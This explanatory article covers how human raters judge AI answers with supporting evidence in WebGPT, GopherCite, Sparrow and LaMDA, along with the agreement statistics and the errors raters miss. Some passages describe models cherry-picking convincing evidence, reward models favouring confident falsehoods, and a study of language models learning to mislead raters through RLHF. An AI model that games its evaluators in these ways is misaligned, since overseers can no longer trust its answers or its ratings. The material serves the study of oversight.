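# Rating interfaces that show evidence and ask about factual support before preference

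## What is an evidence-assisted rating interface?

An evidence-assisted rating interface is a screen where people judge AI language models' answers with the help of a quote, a set of retrieved passages or a search tool for checking facts. Companies that build the models pay these raters and use their judgements to train the next model and measure the current one. In the best-known versions of the interface, the rater marks whether the evidence supports each answer before picking the better answer.

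Three research systems made the method known. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that browses the web and quotes pages to support what it writes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which attaches a verbatim quote to its answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chat system that can display a search result beside its reply.

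### How preference ratings train a model

The basic unit of data is a preference rating, in which a rater sees a question and two answers and says which answer is better overall. Training takes many of these comparisons. The WebGPT project used about 16,000 to train its final reward models and collected about 5,500 more for evaluation, while the GopherCite project used about 33,000 for training.

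The reward model is a second model, which the developers train to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. When one response leads by a point, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit raters' choices, with a tie counting as half a win for each response.

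Once trained, the reward model can score answers in place of the raters. In best-of-n sampling, the answering model writes n answers to the same question (say, 64), and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. WebGPT's best version worked this way. The reward model can also be used for reinforcement learning, which trains the answering model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

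Rating is the only step in this chain where anyone compares an answer with the facts. Suppose that one answer to a question is true but hedged, and the other is false, detailed and confident. A rater who cannot check the claim has to judge by the detail and confidence. If raters choose the false answer in 60 of 100 such pairs, the score gap that best fits their choices is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points in favour of the false answer. Nothing in the reward model's training data marks those 60 choices as mistakes. Best-of-64 sampling will then favour confident detail whether or not it is true, and reinforcement learning will produce more of it.

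Glaese and colleagues say that human supervision works only if the humans are well informed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers some evidence for this concern. It reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors, and it finds preliminary signs that training on such scores makes a model's wording more assertive.

### Supported, true and preferred

For example, a rater might see the question "How old was George Harrison when his first solo album came out?" and the answer "He was 25." Beside the answer, the interface shows a passage with his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968.

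The evidence shown supports the answer because subtracting one date from the other gives 25. If the passage had given only the release date, it would not have supported the answer, even though the answer would still have been true.

Whether the answer is true depends on the facts about Harrison and the album, not on the passage. For example, a fan page that wrongly gives his birth year as 1942 would support the answer "He was 26", which is false.

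A rater could prefer one answer to another while agreeing that both are true and that the evidence supports both. For example, the rater might pick a rival answer that also gives his age as 25 but adds the album's title.

The Harrison example comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which also gives a clear definition of support. A sentence *s*, read in its context so that "he" means Harrison, is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*." Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out whether *P* is correct, which they assign to a separate measure of source quality.

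Rating projects have defined support differently. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. In GopherCite, Menick and colleagues required enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, and told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false. With the fan page as evidence, "He was 26" passes the test of Rashkin and colleagues, but it fails GopherCite's if the rater knows Harrison's birthday, and WebGPT's if the rater thinks the fan page is unreliable. This means "percentage supported" figures from different projects are not directly comparable.

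Nakano and colleagues ask raters whether sources support a claim, rather than whether it is true, because judging the truth of arbitrary claims is very hard. Such claims can be technical, subjective or vague. Comparing a claim with a fixed set of sources is easier, and a developer can write an unambiguous procedure for it. This is a good reason to ask about support, but it means a claim can pass when its only support is an unreliable source, such as a fan page.

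Support alone also doesn't make an answer good. When a user asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a source that said so. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, meaning that it was not a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. In the GopherCite and Sparrow studies, raters therefore judged both properties. The main figure in both studies is the supported and plausible rate, the share of answers that raters mark as having both.

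### Who chooses the evidence

In WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, the answering model supplies the evidence for its own answer. This limits the rater's work. GopherCite's raters read a short quote and were told not to use outside tools such as Google Search. But the model being judged also largely determines what the rater sees. Its control is incomplete because a search engine ranks the pages first. In Sparrow, the model writes only the query, and software then extracts up to 500 characters around the search engine's snippet. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick evidence that raters will find convincing, even if it misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

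A separate tool can look up the evidence instead. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed raters single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. A second AI system broke each sentence into claims, searched the web and selected quotes. In some versions, raters also saw that system's reasoning and verdict. The model that wrote the answer had no influence on the choice of evidence.

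That removes the incentive to cherry-pick, but mistakes can still happen. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of fully automated checking, divides the job into four steps: choosing what to search for, retrieving passages, selecting the few that the judge will read, and reaching a verdict. With a retrieval tool, software does the first three and the rater does the last, so even a careful rater can go wrong because of a bad query she never saw. According to *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), errors in how the evidence is ordered could also lead readers to think the link between claim and source is stronger or weaker than it is.

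A claim can be judged wrongly even after a search finds the right passage. In one condition of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the document collections were so small that a single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still labelled 34 claims with definite answers "not enough information", although the search had returned the full evidence for 33 of them. In some cases the automated judge abstained, and in others a rule that checked its output overturned a definite verdict. Human raters may fail differently, but showing them the evidence does not guarantee that they will use it.

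The remaining design leaves the search to the rater, who chooses the queries and the sources. Nakano and colleagues used it to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They removed the references, hired new raters, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the unassisted raters also did their own research online. A search engine ranks the evidence, but no AI system filters it. This design places the heaviest burden on raters because, as Nakano and colleagues point out, judging an answer without references often takes expertise even with a search engine.

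Real interfaces can mix these. The raters whom Jain and colleagues gave an assistant were free to search the web as well.

### Why ask about facts first

One argument for asking the factual questions before the overall choice is based on the halo effect, the influence of an overall impression on judgements of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Thorndike in 1920. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply it to the rating of AI answers. They argue that people tend to believe text that reads easily, so a fluent answer may get higher factual ratings than it deserves. If so, a rater who has already chosen answer A may judge its facts too leniently, and asking about the facts first would record that judgement before the rater commits to an answer.

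This is a hypothesis. Elangovan and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the order of questions experimentally. They recommend a different remedy, which is to split an answer into single facts and check each one.

Asking about factual support before preference may also have little effect by itself, because raters have to read an answer before judging its support, and reading it is enough to form an impression. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, assertive wording strongly biased factual judgements even when raters were marking specific types of error rather than overall quality.

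The factual questions also come first because the overall choice depends on them, which is probably as important a reason. GopherCite's raters were told to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not, so they had to settle the factual questions before they could choose. Nakano and colleagues say they chose their sequence of steps to make comparisons less ambiguous.

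### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, accuracy and agreement

To test whether an interface helps, a researcher needs answers whose correctness is already known. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a rater flags the ones she believes are wrong.

| | 20 wrong answers | 80 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater flags | 12 | 8 |
| Rater accepts | 8 | 72 |

The hit rate is the share of real errors that she flags, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that she wrongly flags, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all her judgements that are right. She flagged 12 errors and left 72 correct answers unflagged, so she was right on 84 of 100, or 84%.

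Accuracy is the most quoted of these figures and the easiest to misread, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A rater who accepts every answer without reading it scores 80% on this set but catches no errors. If half of the 100 answers were wrong, the rater described earlier would score 75% with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

Raters' measured accuracy depends on where the correct labels come from. Jain and colleagues scored their unassisted raters against "golden" labels for 1,918 sentences and found an average accuracy of 75.1%. The golden labels came from other, higher-quality human raters, so this figure measures agreement with those raters. The scoring also counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate, so it did not separate whether a sentence was supported from whether it was true.

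Projects without trusted labels report agreement rates, which measure how often two raters, or a rater and a researcher, give the same judgement. In WebGPT's comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two called it a draw. Menick and colleagues screened raters by agreement, accepting only those who matched the researchers' judgements at least 85% of the time.

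If two raters give different answers to a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them is wrong, so a pair who disagree on 27 of 100 items cannot average better than 86.5% accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues add that persistent disagreement can point to vague guidelines, an overly complex task or unsuitable raters.

High agreement between raters does not guarantee that they are accurate. If a second rater flags exactly the same 20 answers as the rater in the table, the two agree 100% of the time, but both miss the same 8 errors. Two raters who accept every answer also agree perfectly, and their hit rate is zero. A rater who passes an 85% entrance test has shown that she judges as the researchers do, including where they are mistaken.

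Raters often seem to make the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that taking the majority vote on each sentence, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If errors were independent, five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote. The comparison is rough because the number of ratings varied and ties counted as "inaccurate", but the size of the gap suggests that many of the errors fell on the same sentences, making the majority wrong.

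Nakano and colleagues list better agreement between raters as one benefit of references, which is plausible because all the raters read the same quotes. But a misleading quote pushes every rater in the same direction, so agreement can rise while the hit rate falls.

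## How did WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow have raters check support?

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow gave their raters different tasks. A WebGPT rater marked up two paragraph-length answers claim by claim. A GopherCite rater judged two short answers, each against a single quote. A Sparrow rater first said whether the next line of a conversation would need evidence, then chose that line. These differences determine how far a "supported" mark can be trusted, because they set how much raters had to read, what they could skip and what they had to accept without checking.

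### WebGPT's seven steps

Most of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rater saw one question and two answers, each with its own references. A reference was a passage the model had copied from a web page, together with the page's title and domain name.

Nakano and colleagues wrote this procedure for comparing the two answers:

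1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
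7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

In steps 6 and 7, raters used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. Common knowledge counted as supported even without a reference, and raters did not have to do their own research.

Here is an invented example. The question is "Why do onions make you cry?", and each answer makes three claims.

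| Answer | Claim | Evidence beside it | The rater's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cutting an onion breaks open its cells. | None | Supported (common knowledge), relevant |
| A | An enzyme then helps to make a gas that stings the eyes. | Quote from a university chemistry page | Supported, relevant |
| A | Chilling the onion first reduces the sting. | Quote from a cooking blog | Weakly supported, relevant |
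| B | Onions give off a gas that stings the eyes, and tears wash it out. | Quote from an encyclopedia | Supported, relevant |
| B | Red onions are the worst because they contain the most sulphur. | None | Unsupported, relevant |
| B | Farmers in central Asia were the first to grow onions. | Quote from a history site | Supported, irrelevant |

The question makes sense, so the rater moves on to answer A. She rates the university page as trustworthy and the blog as less so, then marks the three claims. She does the same for answer B. In step 6 she records that B has more unsupported information and more irrelevant information, and that the two answers are about equally coherent.

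For the final rating, Nakano and colleagues encouraged raters to use their best judgement, but to consider these points in roughly this order:

1. Whether the answer contains unsupported information.
2. Whether it answers the core question.
3. Whether it gives other helpful information.
4. How coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors.
5. How much irrelevant information it contains. In extreme cases this could count for more.

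Answer A is better on the first point because B's claim about red onions has no support. Both answer the core question. A's tip about chilling is extra help, and B's line about farming history counts slightly against B. The rater chooses "A better".

Her choice depends partly on step 3. If she decides the cooking blog is unreliable, the chilling tip becomes unsupported too, and the first point no longer clearly separates the answers. Nakano and colleagues call rating sources a difficult judgement call and do not expect everyone to agree with how they made it.

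The order of priority also puts support ahead of answering the question. A rater who applied it literally would prefer an answer that said only "Cutting an onion breaks open its cells" to answer B. That answer never explains the tears, but it contains nothing unsupported. Raters using their best judgement would probably not go that far, but an unsourced claim can still hurt an answer more than an omission does, so training on these ratings encourages a model to stick to what it can quote.

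### Most of the steps were optional

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step only 10% of the time. Otherwise, only the final rating was required. A rater who received the onion question could usually read the two answers, click "A better" and move on without marking any claims.

If the 10% rule had applied throughout, raters would have had to complete the full procedure for about 2,150 of the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons. They could fill in the other parts voluntarily, but a final rating alone shows that the quotes were on the screen without showing that anyone compared the claims with them.

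The arrangement made some sense, because comparing two answers took about ten minutes on average and only the final rating went into training the reward model. The project had final ratings from both the full procedure and the optional one. Comparing these would have shown whether marking each claim changes which answer a rater prefers, but Nakano and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Towards the end of data collection, WebGPT removed the question flags from step 1 because raters seemed to be overusing them. It also made the step 6 ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory. From then on, raters had to say which answer contained more unsupported information, but they still did not have to mark individual claims.

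### WebGPT's raters and their agreement rates

Nakano and colleagues hired 10 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. These contractors, most of whom had a university degree, also wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The five most active supplied about half of all the data, so a few people largely set the standard for a good answer that WebGPT was trained to meet.

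New WebGPT raters watched a video, read a detailed instruction document and worked through a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones. On these shared comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

Because ties get half credit, the same agreement rate can reflect very different amounts of conflict. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They give the same verdict on 60, one of them calls a tie on 26, and they pick opposite sides on 14. Their agreement rate is 60 plus half of 26, or 73%. They would also score 73% if they gave the same verdict on 73 pairs and picked opposite sides on the other 27. The published figure could therefore reflect anywhere from 0 to 27 outright contradictions per 100 pairs.

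Two people who picked answers at random and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time, so 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Raters also matched the researchers about as often as they matched one another, which suggests that many pairs of answers were hard to choose between. If raters had mainly misunderstood the researchers' instructions, they would probably have agreed more with one another than with the researchers.

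### Judging WebGPT without its references

WebGPT's raters used the seven-step procedure to produce training data and to compare the model's answers with answers people had written using the same browsing tool. They preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time.

When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with popular Reddit answers, they removed the references and had new raters use a search engine instead. They did this because their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, and because Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the references would have shown raters which answer was the model's.

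The new instructions were much shorter. Raters compared the answers on accuracy, then on coherence, then on overall usefulness, so the factual question still came first. Nakano and colleagues warned them that answers might contain subtly incorrect or fabricated information. Raters could search the web but were told not to click links inside an answer. They also had to accept an answer that had been accurate at any point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president.

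These raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. The rival answers, the raters and the instructions all differed between the two comparisons, so the gap between 56% and 69% does not measure the effect of references. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% figure, partly because facts are hard to check without references and partly because minimal instructions make it unclear what criteria raters are using.

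### GopherCite's two checks

Nakano and colleagues doubted that their task could easily be broken into much simpler ones. Menick and colleagues gave their raters a smaller task from the start. Each GopherCite answer was a short claim paired with one quote, and software made the model quote the source word for word, so raters did not need to check whether the quote was genuine.

The screen showed two answers to the same question. Each answer's claim appeared in a blue box that looked like a chat message, and its quote appeared in a grey box with the title of the page. Menick and colleagues hid the page's web address because they wanted raters to judge the quote by itself rather than research it.

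Raters had separate boxes to tick for "plausible" and "supported". An answer did not count as plausible if it was unclear whether it made sense as a reply. It did not count as supported if the rater needed any information beyond the quote and the page title to be convinced that the whole answer was true.

The words "whole answer" and "extra information" make this a demanding test, as some of the published ratings show. One question asked for a town on the River Aire in West Yorkshire with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that the town is home to the Castleford Tigers. The answer was rated plausible but not supported, presumably because the quote mentions neither West Yorkshire nor the river. Another question asked for the most famous building in Rennes. GopherCite named the cathedral and gave a quote that described it without calling it famous.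 This answer was also rated plausible but not supported.

An answer can also be rated supported but not plausible, as happened when one user asked whether websites on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, get free domains. GopherCite replied, "No, Tor websites use pseudo-domain names ending in .onion", and gave a matching quote. The quote supports the statement about names, but that statement doesn't answer whether the domains are free.

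Menick and colleagues encouraged raters to be suspicious of the answers, which they said came from an "untrustworthy" machine learning model and could be anything from perfectly correct to a deliberate lie. They encouraged much less suspicion of the evidence, which they described as a legitimate quotation from Wikipedia. They told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, although GopherCite also quoted other websites. This removed WebGPT's third step, in which raters judged the sources. GopherCite raters who doubted a page had to set their doubts aside unless they already knew that the answer was false.

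After ticking the boxes, the rater chose the better answer. If only one answer had both ticks, she had to choose that one. Otherwise she used her own judgment, with some guidance to prefer helpful answers, shorter evidence and natural English. She could also mark a tie between two good answers, mark a tie between two bad ones, or say that she was unsure. Finally, she explained her choice in at least seven words, referring to specific parts of the question and answers.

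GopherCite's design handles carelessness better than WebGPT's did. A WebGPT rater could usually skip marking claims and still submit a normal-looking preference. If a GopherCite rater skipped the check, the boxes stayed empty and counted against the answer, which would make the support rate too low. A rater who ticked every box without reading would still make it too high, which is one reason the choice of raters mattered.

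### How GopherCite chose its raters

Menick and colleagues recruited raters through a crowdsourcing platform, limiting the pool to people in the UK who spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 people rated the same 20 comparisons that the researchers had rated. The 85% pass mark applied to the plausible and supported judgements and to the overall preference, leaving out ties. Only 24 people passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 raters, who supplied all the training data.

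The test had only 20 comparisons, so 85% on the preference question means 17 matches. Someone guessing at random between the two answers would reach that about once in 800 attempts, so the test was good at excluding people who weren't trying. It was less good at separating careful raters from fairly careful ones. A rater whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 75% has about a 23% chance of reaching 17, and one whose long-run agreement is exactly 85% has about a 35% chance of falling short. Raters also had to pass on the other judgements, which made it harder to get through by luck, but the 85% is an entrance test score and doesn't measure how well the pool agreed with the researchers afterwards.

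Every new batch of work also began with four easy examples. After each one, the rater saw the correct answer and a short explanation. Menick and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% of raters passed.

### GopherCite's supported and plausible rates

The first test set came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries with answers from Wikipedia. Menick and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the training data, which left 307. Because raters could skip questions, only 115 had ratings for every system in the comparison. On those 115, the best version of GopherCite had a supported and plausible rate of 80.0%.

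The human baseline, which paired the dataset's short answers with Wikipedia passages that human annotators had selected, scored 83.5%. GopherCite passed for 92 questions and the human baseline for 96. Each percentage has a 90% margin of about six points either way, so a gap of four questions is too small to show that either was better.

The human baseline also shows that 100% was not a realistic target. Raters rejected 19 of the 115 answers, even though an annotator had chosen each passage because it contained the answer. Some of the rejected passages probably needed context the raters did not have, and some rejections were probably mistakes.

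Menick and colleagues also kept the dataset's answers the same and swapped the evidence. The supported and plausible rate was 3.5% with a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 51.3% with the sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer. Since only the evidence changed, raters must have been reading the quotes rather than ticking "supported" just because an answer looked right. But a random sentence is easy to reject, and the experiment does not show how well raters deal with a quote that almost supports a claim.

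The second test set came from ELI5, where answers are longer explanations. The best version of GopherCite passed on 81 of 121 questions (66.9%). Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length, and they note that this favours clearer questions that a system can answer with support.

Harder questions may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 67%, because the raters changed as well. For Natural Questions, three members of the screened pool judged each answer, and the majority decided. For ELI5, Menick and colleagues opened the work to new raters who had passed only the four-question check, and they collected six judgements per answer because they expected to discard some. They counted an even split as a failure. Such splits can happen with six judgements but not with three, so this rule would lower the ELI5 rate slightly.

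Menick and colleagues also compared GopherCite with Reddit answers. They chose Reddit answers that had links and merged GopherCite's claim and quote into one block of text in a similar style, whereas WebGPT's researchers had removed their model's references. Raters still judged whether each answer was plausible and which was better, but they were not asked about support because there was no longer a separate quote to check. Raters preferred GopherCite's answer 42.9% of the time, often because of how the answers were structured. One rater said it was sometimes hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words.

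### Sparrow's question before the answers

Sparrow applied the two checks to conversation, where many of a chatbot's replies, such as an answer to "How are you?", need no evidence. Glaese and colleagues therefore needed raters to judge when to show evidence as well as whether it supported the reply.

The rater read a conversation that ended with the user's message. Before seeing any candidate replies, she answered "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?" Then she saw the replies, usually two with evidence from a web search and two without.

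For each reply with evidence, she answered two questions:

- Is it plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true?
- Does the evidence support it, in the sense of convincing her that it is correct?

For each reply without evidence, she answered these:

- Is it plausible, in the same sense?
- Could quotes from the internet support it?

The rater then chose the best reply, which became the next line of the conversation. This choice gave Glaese and colleagues information about the wording of the reply, the search query behind it and the decision to show evidence.

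The last question about replies without evidence is a weaker check because the rater has no quote to compare with the reply. She has to guess whether a suitable quote exists from what she already knows and how the reply sounds, so a false but familiar claim could easily pass.

Before a confident reply can influence the rater, the opening question records whether she thinks the topic calls for evidence. The GopherCite interface could not do this. Glaese and colleagues compared these judgements with Sparrow's own decisions on 631 turns, including 100 they added because these were conversational and mostly needed no facts. Sparrow's decision matched the rater's about 90% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often two raters agreed that a turn needed evidence.

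In 7% of the cases, or about 44 turns, the rater had asked for evidence and Sparrow showed none. After reading Sparrow's reply, raters changed their minds in 51% of these cases and agreed that evidence would not be useful. In some of the others, Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, for example because the question was medical. In others, the search results were poor or the rater had made a mistake. Raters' judgements can therefore change once they read a reply, but the 51% covers only turns where Sparrow and the rater had disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in general.

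### Sparrow's raters

Glaese and colleagues recruited from a similar group, native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree, but did not use GopherCite's 85% entrance test. Raters first worked through an interactive tutorial of 5 to 10 tasks written by the researchers, which showed the correct answers and an explanation after each task. They then took comprehension checks, and the researchers used data only from people who got at least 75% right.

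When raters chose the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties, which Glaese and colleagues call fairly low. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction is useful here because raters are less likely to match by luck with three options than with two. If random guessing would give 50% agreement, WebGPT's 73% with two answers is about 0.46 on the same kind of scale. The two groups of raters therefore seem to have agreed about equally well, despite the different percentages.

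Some of the disagreement was about evidence. Glaese and colleagues say that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a statement faithfully reflected its source, and that some of the requirements for good behaviour were ambiguous. They add that earlier projects had trained useful models on ratings with low agreement. That argument is fair for preferences, because noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but it is weaker for mistakes that many raters share.

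### Sparrow's supported and plausible rate

Raters judged 78% of the best Sparrow model's replies with evidence to be both supported and plausible. The figure comes from 220 replies, which gives a 90% margin of about 4.6 points either way. (The paper prints a margin of 2.8 points and labels it a 90% interval, but the numbers match one standard error.)

The 78% covers only turns where the rater said evidence was needed and Sparrow provided some. Sparrow provided evidence on 84% of the turns that needed it. Multiplying the two gives a rough rate of 66% for all turns that raters thought needed evidence. Some of the other 34% were harmless, such as the medical questions that Sparrow declined.

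Sparrow's 78% and GopherCite's 67% aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. Glaese and colleagues ran both systems through GopherCite's rating interface on GopherCite's 121 ELI5 questions, with Sparrow set to search every time. Sparrow's supported and plausible rate was 54% and GopherCite's was 59%, each with a margin of about seven points, so this comparison gave no sign that Sparrow supported its answers better.

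The same version of GopherCite also scored lower in the second study, falling from 67% to 59% on the same questions and with the same rating procedure. The margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the difference, as could a new group of raters. A difference of a few points between two published support rates therefore means very little unless the same raters judged both systems at the same time.

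In the same head-to-head test, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, although Sparrow's support rate was no higher. Even when asked about support, raters had other reasons for preferring one answer to another.

### LaMDA's raters could search

Raters for LaMDA, a Google chat model from January 2022, had to find the evidence themselves. They researched the model's claims with a set of tools and then corrected its replies (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*).

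The toolset contained a search system, a calculator and a translator. A rater typed a line of text, and each tool that could handle it returned a result. A query about Rafael Nadal's age, for example, returned "35". For open web pages, the search system returned short snippets with their URLs. LaMDA later used the same tools, so every search a rater ran could serve as an example for the model to copy.

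The rater went through a conversation one statement at a time and considered three questions:

1. Does the statement contain any claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about something other than the character that LaMDA is playing? "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source.
3. Does the claim go beyond common sense?

If the answer to any of these questions was no, the rater marked the statement as good and moved on. Otherwise she researched the claim with the tools. She could then rewrite the statement so that its claims had good sources, and add the web addresses of any pages she had used.

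Thoppilan and colleagues also had a test for common knowledge, which WebGPT had left to each rater's judgement. A claim did not need checking if three different raters all knew it to be true. This test is easy to apply, but it would let through a misconception that all three raters shared.

One example from the study shows what LaMDA learned from these corrections. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first wrote that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is unlikely, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a statement about her background in Japanese flower arranging, with a link. A rater comparing two drafts could have marked the first one down, but that would not have shown the model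 what to search for or what to write instead.

The raters' edits covered about 4,000 conversations. For the final evaluation, three raters judged each of LaMDA's replies to 784 conversation turns, and the majority judgment counted. Of the replies that made claims about the world, 73.2% were "grounded", meaning that authoritative outside sources could support the claims. LaMDA gave the web address of a source in 65% of the replies that needed one.

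LaMDA's 73.2% is a groundedness rate, which differs from GopherCite's supported and plausible rate. GopherCite's raters had to find the support in the quote on the screen, while LaMDA's raters judged whether they could verify a claim by checking a known source. A LaMDA reply could therefore count as grounded without citing anything. The groundedness rating also didn't cover whether the reply was a sensible response to the question, because LaMDA had separate ratings for that.

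Thoppilan and colleagues also asked raters to write replies themselves, some with the tools and some without. The raters' replies contained well-supported claims more often when they could search. LaMDA gave supported information more often than people without the tools, but far less often than people with them. This is evidence that search helps people write accurate replies, which is a different skill from spotting errors in someone else's.

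### The procedures compared

| Rating task | Who picks the evidence | What raters do, in order | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, main comparison | The answering model | Check that the question makes sense; rate the sources; mark each claim for support and relevance; compare the answers on separate qualities; give an overall rating | The overall rating. All other steps only 10% of the time for most of the project. Near the end, also the ratings for unsupported information and coherence |
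| WebGPT against Reddit answers | The rater, with a search engine | Compare accuracy, then coherence, then overall usefulness | A search for any claim that isn't obvious, under the instructions |
| GopherCite | The answering model | Tick "plausible" and "supported" for each answer; choose the better answer; write a reason | A choice, a tie or "unsure", plus a reason of at least seven words. An empty box counts as "no" |
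| Sparrow | The answering model writes the query, and a search engine and software extract the passage | Say whether the reply needs a search; see the replies; judge each for plausibility and for actual or possible support; choose the best | All the questions, for every reply, before the choice |
| LaMDA, training data | The rater, with the search toolset | Decide whether a claim needs a source; research it; rewrite the reply with links | Research for any claim that needs a source. Rewriting is optional |

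## What do raters miss when they judge without evidence?

These procedures are worth the time they take only if raters would otherwise accept false claims. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 show roughly how often raters do so when nobody has picked out the relevant evidence for them. Some raters in these studies could still search the web, and others had the full source text.

### Confident wording and missed errors

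In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. They had five language models from 2023 answer how-to questions, describe products and summarise news articles. They gave the models hidden instructions to write normally, to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", or to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Raters then marked each answer for factual errors and six other kinds of fault. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully marked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

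| Style of answer | Raters marked as factually wrong | Researchers marked as factually wrong | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the raters' figure divided by the researchers' figure. This is the highest the raters' hit rate could be, because any correct answers they flagged by mistake would make the true rate lower.

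Of the three styles, raters flagged the cautious answers most often, although these contained the fewest errors, and the assertive answers least often, although these contained the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Technical vocabulary had no such effect. Raters flagged 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of answers in complex language, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

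These figures are rough. The researchers' percentages match counts of about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. In their first experiment, they combined four raters' judgements by majority. If they did the same here, an error that only one rater noticed would not have been counted. Still, these problems probably don't explain a gap as wide as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

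The instructions asked raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But the pay was 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time, a rater had to read the request and both answers and check each answer for seven kinds of fault, which left very little time for searching.

### Approving wrong answers with the source text in hand

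*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters approved a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the reading task, raters saw a question with two possible answers, along with the model's choice and an argument for that choice. They also had the whole story or article the question was about, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. They had three minutes, though most people would need about 15 to read a text of that length. The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for an incorrect one.

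In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own test cases.

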